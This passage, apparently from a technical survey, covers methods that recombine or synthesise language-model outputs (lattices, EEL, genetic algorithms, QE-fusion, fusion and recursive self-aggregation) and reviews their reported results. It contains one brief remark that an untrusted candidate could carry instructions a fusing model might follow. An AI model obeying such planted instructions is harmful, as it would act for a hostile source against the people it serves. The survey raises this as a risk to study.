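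- Curie won the 1903 prize in chemistry.
- Curie won the 1911 prize in physics.

All four sentences are fluent, but the last two are false. Neither of the original candidates contained an error. A reranker that mostly measures fluency would score the false sentences as highly as the true ones.

Developers take this risk because recombination turns a small amount of stored text into many candidates. If a sentence has ten places with two interchangeable wordings each, merging gives 1,024 versions from a few dozen stored tokens. Problems arise when the choices depend on each other. If a text contains three pairs of linked facts, such as the year and the field, and each fact has two possible values, the facts match in all three pairs in only one version in eight.

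### Lattices and path merging

When a beam search of width 16 summarised news articles, 71% of the tokens it explored never appeared in a finished summary. Many of the discarded texts were acceptable and only slightly less probable than the ones it kept. Xu, Jonnalagadda and Durrett (2021), in *Massive-scale Decoding for Text Generation using Lattices*, replaced beam search with a method that keeps more of this work. It maintains a queue of unfinished texts, ranked by probability:

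1. Take the unfinished text at the head of the queue.
2. If it satisfies the merge rule with an earlier text, join the two and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, run the language model to find the five most probable next tokens, and add the five longer texts to the queue.
4. Move the text with the most probable next token to the head of the queue, so that the search finishes one output before it starts another.
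5. Stop after a fixed number of model runs.

Step 4 is necessary because every added token lowers the probability of a text. Without this step, short texts stay at the head of the queue and the search completes few outputs.

Ideally, the program would merge two texts only if the model would continue both in the same way. Checking this during the search would take too many model runs, so Xu and colleagues use a simpler rule that merges two texts if their last n tokens are identical and their lengths are similar. With n = 2, the rule merges the two sentences about Curie at "prize in". With n = 4, it keeps them apart because "the 1903 prize in" and "the 1911 prize in" differ. The rule would merge them even with n = 4 if they shared a longer phrase, such as "prize from the Swedish Academy in".

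After a merge, a token can have several possible histories, but the language model can read only one. The program therefore gives each token a canonical path, the only route to it without merges. The model calculates the probabilities of later tokens from this path alone.

In the Curie example, suppose the search finishes the sentence about 1903 first. When it reaches "Curie won the 1911 prize in", it merges this text with the earlier one and stops extending it. The lattice now contains the false sentence "Curie won the 1911 prize in physics", which the model has never scored as a whole. The true sentence may be lost, because "chemistry" can enter only as a continuation of the sentence about 1903, where an accurate model would give it a low probability.

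Xu and colleagues tested the merge rule with n = 4 on 1,000 merges from each of two versions of their method. RCB merges the two texts only at their last token. ZIP also merges the matching tokens before it, which produces a smaller graph with more paths. They let the model continue both texts for four more tokens, taking the most probable token each time. The continuations were identical in 71.2% of cases for RCB and 62.5% for ZIP. Different continuations aren't always errors, since both may fit both texts, but more than a quarter of the merges broke the assumption behind the method.

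The table shows results for BART, a model from 2020, on 100 news articles from XSum, a summarisation benchmark. ROUGE-2 measures how many pairs of neighbouring words a summary shares with a human-written one. The best path is the one with the highest ROUGE-2, so finding it requires the human summary. An automatic grammar checker counted the errors. All methods used about the same number of model runs.

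| Search method | Paths | ROUGE-2, best path | ROUGE-2, average path | Grammar errors per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 20 | 26.3 | 17.7 | 3 |
| Nucleus sampling at 80% | 20 | 30.2 | 14.5 | 5 |
| New search, no merging | 30 | 30.1 | 15.6 | 4 |
| New search with RCB | 7,758 | 35.8 | 15.2 | 8 |
| New search with ZIP | 95,744 | 36.8 | 13.2 | 14 |

Merging with RCB improved the best summary by 5.7 points and barely changed the average one, though it doubled the number of grammar errors. ZIP produced 12 times as many paths as RCB but improved the best summary by only 1 point and made the average summary worse.

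Translation left less room for merging. From French into English, RCB raised the BLEU score of the best path from 53.2 to 64.6 but lowered the average from 33.7 to 25.3. (BLEU measures the overlap of words and phrases with a human translation.) ZIP tripled the number of paths to about 146,000, but the best path scored only 56.8 and the average was 16.9, so the larger pool was worse even under oracle selection. Xu and colleagues attribute the lower scores to bad merges that led the search towards poor translations.

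Neither of these measures can detect the errors in the Curie example. If the human summary is "Curie won the 1911 prize in chemistry", the false sentence "Curie won the 1911 prize in physics" shares five of the summary's six pairs of adjacent words and gets a ROUGE-2 of 83%. The true sentence "Curie received the Nobel for chemistry in 1911" is also grammatical, but it shares none of those pairs and gets 0%.

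Xu and colleagues checked facts only by manually inspecting some outputs. They report that merging itself did not introduce significant factual errors, but they did find factual errors where the model was guessing. For example, the lattice contained several different years after "The company, founded in". They also found bad merges, such as "GPs, nurses and nurses". They don't say how many outputs they inspected or give an error rate, so false combinations could still be fairly common in lattices with thousands of paths.

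### Reranking a whole lattice at once

A reranker normally has to process each complete path separately, which takes too long for a lattice with thousands of paths. With EEL, Singhal and colleagues avoid most of this work by scoring each token once instead of once for every path that contains it.

This requires a token-factored reranker, which scores a text by averaging its tokens' scores. Each token's score depends only on the input and the text up to that token, so if 1,000 paths begin with the same five words, those words have the same scores in all of them. This restriction makes the reranker slightly weaker. In translation, texts selected with token-factored rerankers had COMET scores about 0.02 lower on average than those selected with a comparable unrestricted reranker.

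The program gives the reranker all the lattice's tokens in a single sequence. The reranker is a Transformer, a type of neural network that normally lets each token draw on every earlier token. In a lattice, "1903" and "1911" would then influence each other even though no path contains both. An attention mask prevents this by listing which earlier tokens each token can draw on. If a token has several histories, the mask keeps one at random.

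With one mask, the reranker compares only the paths that fit the chosen histories. In the Curie lattice, it compares either the two sentences about 1903 or the two about 1911. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeat the process with eight random masks and return the best result. Eight masks almost always cover both years, but they cover much less of a complicated lattice. A path through five merges, each with two possible histories, has a 1/32 chance of being included by one mask and a 22% chance of being included by at least one of eight masks.

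Reranking one French–English lattice took 0.091 seconds with one mask, 0.252 seconds with eight and 17.95 seconds when the reranker scored every path separately. Using one mask was about 200 times faster than scoring every path, or about five times faster when the 4.1 seconds needed to generate the lattice are included. With eight masks, the chosen translation had a reranker score of 0.720, compared with 0.743 for the best path in the lattice and an average of 0.605 for a random path.

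The next table compares the lattices with beam searches of width 50, which took about as long to run. Singhal and colleagues ran mBART, a translation model from 2020, on 500 inputs per language pair. The first two rows give the reranker's scores, and the others give COMET scores, calculated with a human reference translation.

| Candidate | French–English | English–German | English–Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
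| Average, beam search (reranker score) | 0.618 | 0.611 | 0.640 |
| Average, lattice (reranker score) | 0.605 | 0.582 | 0.631 |
| Oracle selection, beam search (COMET) | 0.761 | 0.664 | 0.702 |
| Oracle selection, lattice (COMET) | 0.789 | 0.677 | 0.775 |
| Reranker's choice, beam search (COMET) | 0.689 | 0.576 | 0.562 |
| EEL's choice with eight masks, lattice (COMET) | 0.674 | 0.545 | 0.593 |

The lattices' best candidates were better than beam search's, but their average candidates were worse, and their selection gaps were about 0.04 wider in all three language pairs. The lattice improved the oracle's choice by 0.073 for English–Russian, more than offsetting the wider gap, but by only 0.028 for French–English, so the returned translations there got worse. More than half of the extra gap in French–English came from EEL's shortcut. When the reranker processed every path in the lattice, its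 choice scored 0.698, slightly above beam search.

Singhal and colleagues had trained the reranker to predict COMET scores, so COMET was not a held-out scorer here. If COMET scores translations with some fault too highly, the reranker probably learned to do the same, and selecting those translations would count as an improvement. For summaries, they trained the reranker to count different nouns, and the lattice raised the average from 8.6 to 11.1. They chose this target to test the method and don't claim it measures quality.

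### Breeding translations with a genetic algorithm

A lattice merges texts only where they share words. Jon and Bojar (2023), in *Breeding Machine Translations*, dropped this requirement and relied on the score to remove bad combinations. Their genetic algorithm treats translations as a population that changes over many generations:

1. Generate 20 translations by beam search and 20 by sampling, and copy each one 50 times to make a population of 2,000.
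2. For each translation, draw two others at random and keep the highest-scoring of the three as a parent.
3. Take the parents in pairs. With a probability of 10%, cut both at the same random position and swap the ends. This step is called crossover.
4. Replace, insert or delete a few tokens at random. This is called mutation.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 300 generations, then return the translation with the highest score.

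Cutting the two Curie sentences after the fourth word produces both false combinations. Crossover can also produce nonsense because the cut depends only on position. If the other parent is "The prize in 1911 went to Curie for chemistry", one of the new sentences is "Curie won the 1903 went to Curie for chemistry".

Jon and Bojar used a Czech–English model they had trained themselves. They tested only 150 sentences because the algorithm scores up to 600,000 translations per sentence. With the slowest metrics, the test took five days on one graphics card, or 48 minutes per sentence.

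The held-out scorers were UniTE and BLEURT, two neural metrics. Jon and Bojar consider UniTE more trustworthy, partly because it comes from a different team than COMET. The QE metric in the table is a version of COMET. The three-metric score is the sum of the QE metric, ordinary COMET and BLEU. The last two need a reference, so the algorithm used the original candidates instead, as in MBR decoding.

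| Method | QE score | UniTE | BLEURT | Outputs not in the original pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable translation | 0.244 | 0.300 | 0.707 | 0% |
| Reranking, QE metric only | 0.384 | 0.327 | 0.714 | 0% |
| Reranking, three metrics | 0.362 | 0.369 | 0.726 | 0% |
| Genetic algorithm, three metrics | 0.420 | 0.395 | 0.717 | 70% |
| Genetic algorithm, QE metric and COMET | 0.478 | 0.344 | 0.696 | 86% |
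| Genetic algorithm, QE metric only | 0.555 | 0.032 | 0.602 | 99% |

The runs with the QE metric alone are a clear case of reranker overfitting. Reranking the 40 original translations with this metric raised the UniTE score slightly. When the algorithm could also build new translations, the QE score rose much further, but the UniTE score fell almost to zero. The metric was therefore flawed in both cases, but the original pool contained few translations that scored well because of the flaw.

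With three metrics, the benefit over reranking was small. The UniTE score rose from 0.369 to 0.395, while BLEURT fell slightly. On UniTE, 43% of the sentences scored higher than their reranked counterparts and 35% scored lower. With 150 sentences, a gap this large between those shares would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time. Human ratings of the translations produced by the genetic algorithm are a more direct test than either metric.

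The most extreme outputs come from runs in which mutation could insert any word from an English word list. A Czech sentence meaning that a chef killed a model was initially translated as "Model was killed by chef." Optimising for the QE metric changed this to "Model Kiranti Tarkio killed by molluscan stalkier", which raised the QE score from 0.28 to 0.64 but lowered UniTE from 0.70 to −1.22. The QE metric gave high scores to rare words and invented names and seemed to penalise punctuation. In these runs, the algorithm raised the QE score for 148 of the 150 sentences, and UniTE fell for 142 of those.

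Recombination alone did not cause this failure, because words like "molluscan" were in none of the candidates. A few runs tested crossover without mutation. With chrF as the selecting metric, reranking gave a UniTE score of 0.306. Crossover alone lowered it to 0.255, and adding mutation, even when restricted to words from the original candidates, lowered it to 0.021. With COMET as the only selecting metric, crossover made almost no difference (0.345, compared with 0.341 for reranking). Most of the damage under chrF therefore came from changing single words.

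Jon and Bojar also cite earlier studies that found neural metrics insensitive to errors in names and numbers. Splicing two correct candidates can create such errors. In one of their own examples, optimising for the QE metric changed "within the US" to "within Scotland", and the sentence's QE score went up.

### Replacing spans with QE-fusion

Vernikos and Popescu-Belis (2024), in *Don't Rank, Combine! Combining Machine Translation Hypotheses Using Quality Estimation*, use a more cautious search. It starts from the best existing translation and changes only the places where other candidates differ from it. Suppose one candidate translates a headline with "Fire in French chemical plant", where "at" would be more idiomatic. Another uses "at" but says that someone "cleared" the fire instead of extinguishing it. A spliced translation can combine the better preposition with the better verb. The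 algorithm, QE-fusion, works as follows:

1. Score all candidates with CometKiwi, a QE metric, and take the highest-scoring one as the base.
2. Compare the base with every other candidate and list the spans where they differ, along with the alternatives for each span.
3. At the first such span, try every alternative and score each resulting translation as a whole.
4. Keep the b highest-scoring translations, including unchanged ones.
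5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the remaining spans and return the highest-scoring translation.

The unchanged base remains one of the candidates, so the final CometKiwi score can't be lower than that of ordinary reranking. A higher CometKiwi score is therefore no evidence that the translations are better.

The metric scores each combination as a whole, so it can in principle give a low score to a mismatch between year and field. But the algorithm changes only one span at a time, which makes linked changes difficult. To turn the sentence about 1903 and physics into the one about 1911 and chemistry, it first has to change the year, which makes the sentence false. If the metric detects the error and b is small, the algorithm discards the false sentence and never reaches the one about chemistry. If the metric misses the error, the false sentence may survive to the end.

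Vernikos and Popescu-Belis tested QE-fusion on five language pairs, mostly with five candidates per sentence. With language models as the translators, it scored best in 51 of 56 comparisons with other methods, including beam search and MBR. The table gives English–German results for four models from 2022 to 2024.

| Translation model | COMET-22, reranking | COMET-22, QE-fusion | BLEURT, reranking | BLEURT, QE-fusion |
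|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyLM-1.7B | 78.02 | 79.62 | 67.21 | 68.67 |
| Llama2-7B | 82.73 | 83.63 | 71.04 | 71.96 |
| Tower-7B | 85.86 | 86.23 | 75.19 | 75.68 |
| NLLB-3.3B | 86.25 | 86.74 | 76.60 | 76.81 |

The gains were largest for the weakest translator. NLLB, a model built specifically for translation, gained little in BLEURT, which Vernikos and Popescu-Belis attribute to its less varied candidates. Raising the sampling temperature made the candidates more varied and slightly widened QE-fusion's advantage over reranking, but both methods produced worse translations at high temperatures. The best temperatures were between 0.4 and 0.6.

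COMET-22 is a weak check on these results because it has the same training pipeline and number of parameters as CometKiwi. Vernikos and Popescu-Belis acknowledge this and also report BLEURT, BLEU and chrF scores, which showed similar gains over reranking. BLEURT is the more useful of the two scores in the table, though it is also a neural metric and could share some of CometKiwi's errors.

The metrics can disagree sharply when QE-fusion is compared with a system that is not a reranker. LMCor is a model trained to read the candidates and write a corrected translation. On the output of the language model XGLM, it scored 25.2 BLEU, compared with 18.6 for QE-fusion, but QE-fusion scored about 4 points higher on COMET and 3 points higher on BLEURT. Vernikos and Popescu-Belis suggest that LMCor's higher BLEU may come from imitating the style of its training translations.

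They also enlarged the pool from 5 to 200 candidates for English–German with XGLM. QE-fusion scored higher than reranking on BLEURT at every pool size, and with 5, 10 or 25 candidates it matched an oracle that chose from the original pool. This shows how recombination can overcome the limit of choosing only from existing candidates. However, the comparison slightly favors QE-fusion because the oracle chose by COMET, so the pool may have contained candidates with higher BLEURT scores than the ones it chose.

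With a pool of five candidates, more than half of QE-fusion's spliced translations did not appear even among 200 samples from the same model. QE-fusion returned one of the original candidates less than 40% of the time with five candidates and about 20% with 200. These figures show that it does more than imitate a larger pool, but they are weak evidence of translation quality. The test required an exact match, and a model may often produce equally good versions of a long sentence without ever repeating it word for word.

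### Hallucinations in spliced translations

A hallucination in translation is text that has little to do with the source. Vernikos and Popescu-Belis estimated how often hallucinations occurred by counting translations with an spBLEU score below 3. spBLEU measures the overlap in word pieces between a translation and a human reference, and a score below 3 means that almost nothing matches. The table gives the percentage of Chinese-to-English translations that scored below 3.

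| Translation model | Random candidate | MBR with COMET | QE reranking | QE-fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-1.3B | 15.6 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| NLLB-3.3B | 15.9 | 9.0 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| PolyLM-1.7B | 20.4 | 16.3 | 13.9 | 12.5 |
| XGLM-2.9B | 59.4 | 35.4 | 17.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama2-7B | 5.8 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 3.1 |

QE-fusion had the lowest rate for every model except NLLB-3.3B, and for all five models when translating from German into French. But most of the reduction came from selection. For XGLM, reranking lowered the rate from 59.4% to 17.3%, and splicing lowered it only slightly more, to 16.1%.

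The threshold detects complete failures, such as output on an unrelated subject. A translation with the wrong year or a missing negation would still share most of its words with the reference and pass, while a correct but unusual translation of a short sentence could count as a hallucination. The results therefore show that splicing did not increase the number of complete failures, but not how many small factual errors it introduced.

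### How freely the methods splice

Ordinary best-of-N can make a strange output at most N times as likely as it is in a single sample, but recombination removes this limit. A spliced output may have a probability close to zero under the original model and still be selected. The only remaining protections are the rules for joining text and the scores used to check the result.

| Method | Where it can change the text | What scores the new text | Scorers used in evaluation |
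|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice search | After n shared tokens, if lengths are similar | The language model, from one history per token | ROUGE, BLEU and a grammar checker |
| EEL | As in lattice search | A token-factored reranker, on a random subset of paths | COMET, which the reranker learned to predict |
| Genetic algorithm | Anywhere, including single-word mutations | One or more metrics, on the whole text | UniTE and BLEURT, among others |
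| QE-fusion | Where a candidate differs from the best one | CometKiwi, on the whole text | COMET-22, BLEURT, BLEU and chrF |

The genetic algorithm imposes the fewest restrictions and had the worst failures, but it also searched far more widely, scoring up to 600,000 translations per sentence. QE-fusion took about five times as long as reranking, so with a pool of five it probably scored a few dozen. The two experiments also used different QE metrics, and CometKiwi is the newer one. We therefore can't tell from comparing them how much of the damage came from free splicing and how much from longer optimisation or a weaker metric.

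The genetic algorithm had the most independent evaluation, because its evaluation metric, UniTE, came from another team, but the test covered only 150 sentences. The best evidence that splicing improves translations beyond reranking is QE-fusion's gain in BLEURT, which was consistent across models and languages, though small for the better models. The lattice experiments used scorers independent of the search, but they measured the best and average paths and didn't test whether a reranker could find the good ones. EEL tested this, but it scored the results with the metric its reranker had learned to predict.

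### Variants from 2025 and 2026

One way to avoid bad joins is to use the quality metric while the model is still writing. *Quality-Aware Decoding* (2025), a separate work from the 2022 paper with a similar title, trains a QE model to estimate the probability that each token is free of errors. During the search, it combines two averages for every partial translation:

- the average log probability of the tokens under the translation model;
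- the average log probability, under the QE model, that the tokens are correct.

A weight determines how much each average counts toward the combined score. Scoring every possible next token this way would take too much computation. The translation model extends and scores each partial translation as a whole, unlike a merged path in a lattice. This removes errors from merging, but a mistake that the quality estimation (QE) model misses can still raise the combined score.

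Splicing has also moved from words to whole steps of reasoning. In *Test-Time Scaling with Diffusion Language Models via Reward-Guided Stitching* (2026), the generator is a diffusion language model, which fills in many tokens of a text in parallel instead of writing them one by one. The method has five stages:

1. The generator writes N solutions to a problem, and the program divides each one into steps.
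2. A process reward model, a reranker that judges individual steps, gives each step a score between 0 and 1.
3. The program finds the best solution by the geometric mean of its step scores and keeps all of its steps.
4. It adds every step from the other solutions that scores above a threshold, then sorts all the steps by their position in the original solutions.
5. A second language model reads the steps with their scores and writes the final answer.

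The geometric mean gives a lot of weight to a single bad step. A solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 has an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43, so it ranks below a solution with three scores of 0.6.

Sorting by position can produce the same kind of mismatch as in the Curie example. If one solution uses x for the number of apples and another uses it for their price, two correct steps can contradict each other when they appear together. A process reward model that scored each step within its own solution would give both a high score. In the last stage, the second model may be able to repair the contradiction, because it doesn't have to copy the steps. This stage also makes the method more like synthesis, which outperformed best-of-N in *HERIT* (2026) for translating Hanja, the Chinese characters used in Korean historical records, into English.

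## Experiments in which a model writes a new answer from the candidates

In synthesis, a program puts all the candidates into one prompt, and a language model reads them and writes a new answer. With x for the question and y₁ to y_N for the candidates, the new answer is a sample from

p(new answer | x, y₁, …, y_N)

The model can copy one candidate, combine several or write something that none of them contained. Suppose three candidates attempt the same problem, each uses a wrong method in a different step, and all three final answers are wrong. No reranker can return a right answer, but a model writing a new one can still reach it by following the two candidates that agree at each step. But if three of four candidates share a mistake, the model may follow them and discard the only right answer.

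Early experiments trained a model specifically to write the new answer. SummaFusion (2022) wrote a new summary from several candidate summaries. LLM-Blender (2023) combined the outputs of several language models. *Making, not Taking, the Best of N* (Khairi, D’souza and colleagues, 2025) describes LLM-Blender as two modules, one that ranks candidates in pairs and one that fuses the top-ranked ones. Most of the newer experiments prompt an ordinary language model instead, though *The Majority is not always right* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to combine solutions.

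All the candidates have to fit in the prompt, so five solutions of 8,000 tokens each take up 40,000 tokens. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) identifies this length as the main bottleneck, because the model, whose weights stay fixed, can use the candidates only by attending to a very long text.

### Synthesis compared with majority vote

Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Compute as Teacher*, tested synthesis with three small open models from 2024 and 2025. For maths, the procedure was:

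1. The model writes eight candidate solutions.
2. A program puts them into a prompt, without the original question.
3. The model summarises the candidates, points out contradictions and suggests how to resolve them.
4. The model writes a unified solution with a final answer.

Leaving out the question makes it harder for the model to ignore the candidates and solve the problem from scratch. In a preliminary test, including the question changed accuracy by only 0.4 points.

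The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and scores on HealthBench, a set of healthcare conversations. In the third row, the model itself chose the best of its eight candidates. The standard errors are about 2 points for MATH-500 and 1 point for HealthBench.

| Method | MATH-500: Gemma 3 4B | MATH-500: Qwen 3 4B | MATH-500: Llama 3.1 8B | HealthBench: Gemma 3 4B | HealthBench: Qwen 3 4B | HealthBench: Llama 3.1 8B |
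|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 70 | 79 | 42 | 36 | 39 | 29 |
| Majority vote | 74 | 81 | 53 | – | – | – |
| Model's own choice | 72 | 82 | 54 | 37 | 40 | 32 |
| Synthesis | 75 | 86 | 53 | 42 | 44 | 35 |

In maths, synthesis clearly beat the other methods only with Qwen, and another table in the same paper gives 81% for Qwen's synthesised answers instead of 86%. The gains on HealthBench were more consistent. GPT-4o, which had no part in writing the answers, marked them against criteria written by physicians. But this marking gives credit for each point covered, which suits an answer that combines points from eight candidates. The competing reranker was also weak, because it was the same small model rather than a trained reward model.

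Jayalath and colleagues also measured how often the synthesised answer differed from the majority answer on MATH-500, averaging over seven runs. With Qwen, the two differed on 4.8% of questions, and the synthesised answer was right in 86.3% of those cases. With Gemma, they differed on 7.4%, and the synthesised answer was right in 81.5% of those cases.

When synthesis is right and differs from the majority, the majority must be wrong, so with Qwen, synthesis corrected the majority on 4.1% of questions and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on at most 0.7%. The net gain is at least 3.5 points, which fits the table. For Gemma, the same calculation gives at least 4.7 points, but the table shows a gain of 1 point. The two sets of figures may come from different runs, or the program may have counted some equivalent answers as different.

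On about 1% of questions, synthesis was right although all eight candidates were wrong. One of these problems required dividing 1/137 + 2i by 1/137, which gives 1 + 274i. Two candidates made different mistakes in this step, and the others also made calculation errors. However, a ninth independent sample would also sometimes be right when the first eight were wrong. The coverage that Chow and colleagues measured for the weaker Gemma 2B implies that this would happen on about 1.3% of MATH problems. The 1% figure alone is therefore weak evidence that the model combined the candidates' reasoning.

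A control experiment with Qwen is more convincing. With one candidate in the prompt, synthesis scored 80%, compared with 79% for the candidate alone. With eight, it scored 85%, compared with 81% for majority vote. The benefit thus came from having several candidates to compare rather than from a second attempt at the problem. The synthesised solutions were about as long as the candidates (639 tokens versus 634), so longer reasoning doesn't explain the gain.

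Synthesis depends on differences among the candidates. Jayalath and colleagues trained the model on the synthesised answers, which made its single answers better but also more alike. By the end of training, synthesising an answer from eight new candidates gave very little improvement over a single answer.

### Fusion compared with a trained reranker

Khairi and colleagues compared synthesis, which they call fusion, with best-of-N using a strong reranker. Both methods received the same five candidates, sampled at temperature 0.7. The reranker was an in-house reward model that would have placed 11th on RewardBench 2, a public ranking of reward models, in September 2025. Command A, a model with 111 billion parameters, wrote the fused answers.

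For open-ended prompts in 11 languages, GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Command A wrote the candidates as well as fusing them, fusion won 3.8 percentage points more often than best-of-N on average. It did better in nine languages and worse in Chinese and Arabic. When the much smaller Aya Expanse 8B wrote the candidates, the average advantage was about 8 points. This second comparison overstates the benefit of fusion, because a fuser with 111 billion parameters can improve a small model's answers from its own knowledge, while a reranker can only choose among them.

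GPT-4o and the fuser, Command A, come from different companies, so there was no obvious reason for GPT-4o to rate Command A's writing too highly. It might still rate answers higher for looking comprehensive, which could help fusion even when the added points are wrong.

In translation from English, Khairi and colleagues used XCometXL as a held-out scorer. It is a neural metric that compares a translation with a human reference. Fusion scored higher than best-of-N in all ten languages, with a margin of 11.4 points in Korean. In German, Russian and Chinese it even beat oracle selection, by 0.8 points in Chinese. (The paper's introduction puts the gain over best-of-N at 3.7 points, but the margins in its chart average about 7.5.)

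The results on factual questions are stronger evidence because they don't depend on a judge's preferences. GeoFactX is a set of geography questions in five languages. Five models each wrote one answer to each question, and Khairi and colleagues then fused the five answers or used the reward model to choose one. The reward score in the table comes from the same reward model.

| Source of the answer | Correct answers | Reward score |
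|---|---|---|
| Command A | 40.5% | 6.30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.1% | 6.46 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41.9% | 6.52 |
| Kimi K2 | 46.6% | 6.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.9% | 6.43 |
| Best-of-5 | 49.8% | 7.11 |
| Fusion by Command A | 58.6% | 7.86 |

Command A was the least accurate of the five models on its own, yet its fused answers were correct more often than those of any other model. Its own knowledge can't explain this, so it must have made good use of the other answers. The reward model added less than a point to the accuracy of the best single model.

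Fusion seems to depend on varied candidates. In a test on 1,000 general prompts, answers fused from five different models' candidates beat Gemini 2.5 Flash 65.4% of the time, compared with 61.0% for best-of-5. With five samples from DeepSeek-V3 alone, the two methods were almost equal, at 59.0% and 58.9%.

The fuser also has to be large enough. The smallest one that Khairi and colleagues tried, Gemma 3 4B, gave better results when it rated the candidates than when it fused them. Replacing a fuser of 27 billion parameters with one of 111 billion raised the win rate by 5.5 points. Fusion with two candidates gave about the same improvement as best-of-N with four, and both methods levelled off after about seven. The largest pool in this test had 15 candidates, which is too few to show the overfitting that other studies found with hundreds.

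Results on grade-school maths were mixed, and fusion sometimes did worse than best-of-N. Khairi and colleagues suggest that fusion may not suit questions with a single short answer, or that the fuser would need special training for them. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) cites Qi and colleagues' finding that synthesised outputs often just copy a candidate, and argues that a model trained to compare candidates and choose one can do equally well. Choosing is also easier to train, because a program can check every candidate in advance, whereas each newly written answer needs a new check.

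Open-ended text leaves more room for combining candidates. Khairi and colleagues traced the wording of fused answers back to the candidates and found passages from all five models, with only a small share of new words. Command A's candidates supplied 42% to 48% of the text, depending on the language. The reward model, which could only select one complete answer, selected Command A's for 52% to 77% of the prompts.

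Fusion also has a security weakness, because a candidate from an untrusted model could contain instructions that the fuser might follow. Khairi and colleagues consider this more likely with fusion than with best-of-N, but they did not test hostile candidates.

### Recursive self-aggregation

One prompt can hold only a few long solutions. Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, get around this limit by repeating synthesis on small random groups:

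1. The model writes N solutions.
2. The program draws N random groups from this pool, each with K different solutions.
3. For each group, the model reads the question and the K solutions and writes an improved one.
4. The N new solutions replace the old pool.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until there have been T pools, and the program returns a random solution from the last one.

In the main experiments, N was 16, K was 4 and T was 10. Each solution could have up to 8,192 tokens, so a group of four took up to about 33,000 tokens, while a prompt with all 16 would have taken up to about 131,000.

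In one example, the model had to add up the divisors of 9! that end in 1. Only the second of four candidates used Legendre's formula to find the prime factors, and only the fourth used the fact that no even number can end in 1. The new solution combined both ideas, which left ten divisors to check. It arranged them in a table that did not appear in any candidate and reached the correct sum, 103.

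The next table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model from 2025. AIME and HMMT are maths competitions, and SuperGPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. A program checked the answers, so no judge was involved.

| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single solution | 43.9 | 27.2 | 49.6 | 41.9 |
| Majority vote, 160 solutions | 68.3 | 35.0 | – | 48.2 |
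| Ten rounds of revising one solution | 53.3 | 39.2 | 51.4 | 43.5 |
| One synthesis from four solutions | 56.5 | 36.2 | 51.9 | 45.9 |
| Recursive self-aggregation | 73.2 | 47.6 | 56.7 | 47.4 |

The recursive method was best on three of the four benchmarks. Majority vote was 0.8 points ahead on SuperGPQA, which is within the margin of error for a single run on 1,000 questions. The two maths competitions, AIME and HMMT, have only 30 problems each. The recursive method beat majority vote by about one and a half problems on AIME and almost four on HMMT.

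The methods in these comparisons used different amounts of computation. Majority vote used as many solutions as the recursive method, but the recursive method also processed four earlier solutions for nearly every new one. A single synthesis used only five generations, so its lower accuracy doesn't prove that repeated synthesis is better than using the same computation in another way.

Most of the benefit came from letting the model compare solutions at all. When K is 1, the model can only revise one solution at a time, and accuracy rose most when K went from 1 to 2. On most tasks, it rose little beyond K = 3. The method also worked with a much stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, even though the program could pass on only summaries of that model's reasoning. Its score on the public problems of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, rose from 37.8% to 59.3%.

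Training a model to solve problems can make it worse at combining candidate solutions. In four of five tests, the small Qwen model did worse with recursive self-aggregation after ordinary reinforcement learning for correct answers than before it. When half of the training prompts also contained four candidate solutions, the trained model did significantly better than the original in four of the five tests. Solving problems and combining solutions therefore seem to be partly separate skills.

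### Keeping claims that several samples support

Long factual answers rarely match as a whole, but they often share individual claims. Atomic Self-Consistency (2024) splits several sampled answers into claims, groups the claims that match, and keeps the groups with enough support. A language model then writes an answer from the claims that remain.

The required level of support determines which errors the method makes. Suppose there are five independent samples, each with a 40% chance of containing a certain true claim and a 5% chance of containing a certain false one.

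| Samples that must contain the claim | Chance of keeping the true claim | Chance of keeping the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 92% | 23% |
| At least 2 | 66% | 2% |
| At least 3 | 32% | 0.1% |

Requiring a claim to appear in three samples removes almost every such false claim, but also two thirds of the true ones. Requiring two is a reasonable compromise here. The method works because this false claim is a random error that rarely recurs. If it were a common misconception that appeared in 40% of samples, it would be kept as often as the true claim at any threshold.

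Shamay (2026), in *Token Optimization and Context Window Management in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, compared fusion by a language model with the union, in which a program keeps every item that appears on at least one list, the lowest possible threshold. The task was to find the relevant items in a collection of workplace messages, and DeepSeek-V3.2 made five independent lists. In fusion, the same model wrote a new list from all five. Shamay also tested best-of-5, in which the model judged which list was best.

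Shamay measured recall, the share of the relevant items that the final list contained. Fusion's recall was 4.8 percentage points below best-of-5's and 7.3 points below the union's, because the model tended to drop correct items that appeared in only one list. Changing the prompt to favour recall reduced the gap with the union to 0.2 points.

No method that works only from the five lists can have higher recall than the union, which contains every item on them. The union also keeps every wrong item, but recall doesn't penalise that. The useful findings are how much recall fusion lost and that changing the prompt recovered most of it. The evidence is narrow because all the messages came from one person's working week and Shamay alone decided which were relevant. The union is still a sensible first choice when missing an item is a serious problem and a person can easily delete wrong ones, because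 it needs no extra model call.

### Errors that replace reranker overfitting

Synthesizing one new answer from the candidates doesn't involve picking the highest of N scores, so it avoids the usual cause of reranker overfitting. On GeoFactX, the synthesized answers had higher reward scores than the candidates the reward model had chosen, and were correct more often. But synthesis has its own typical errors, and larger candidate pools don't necessarily reduce them.

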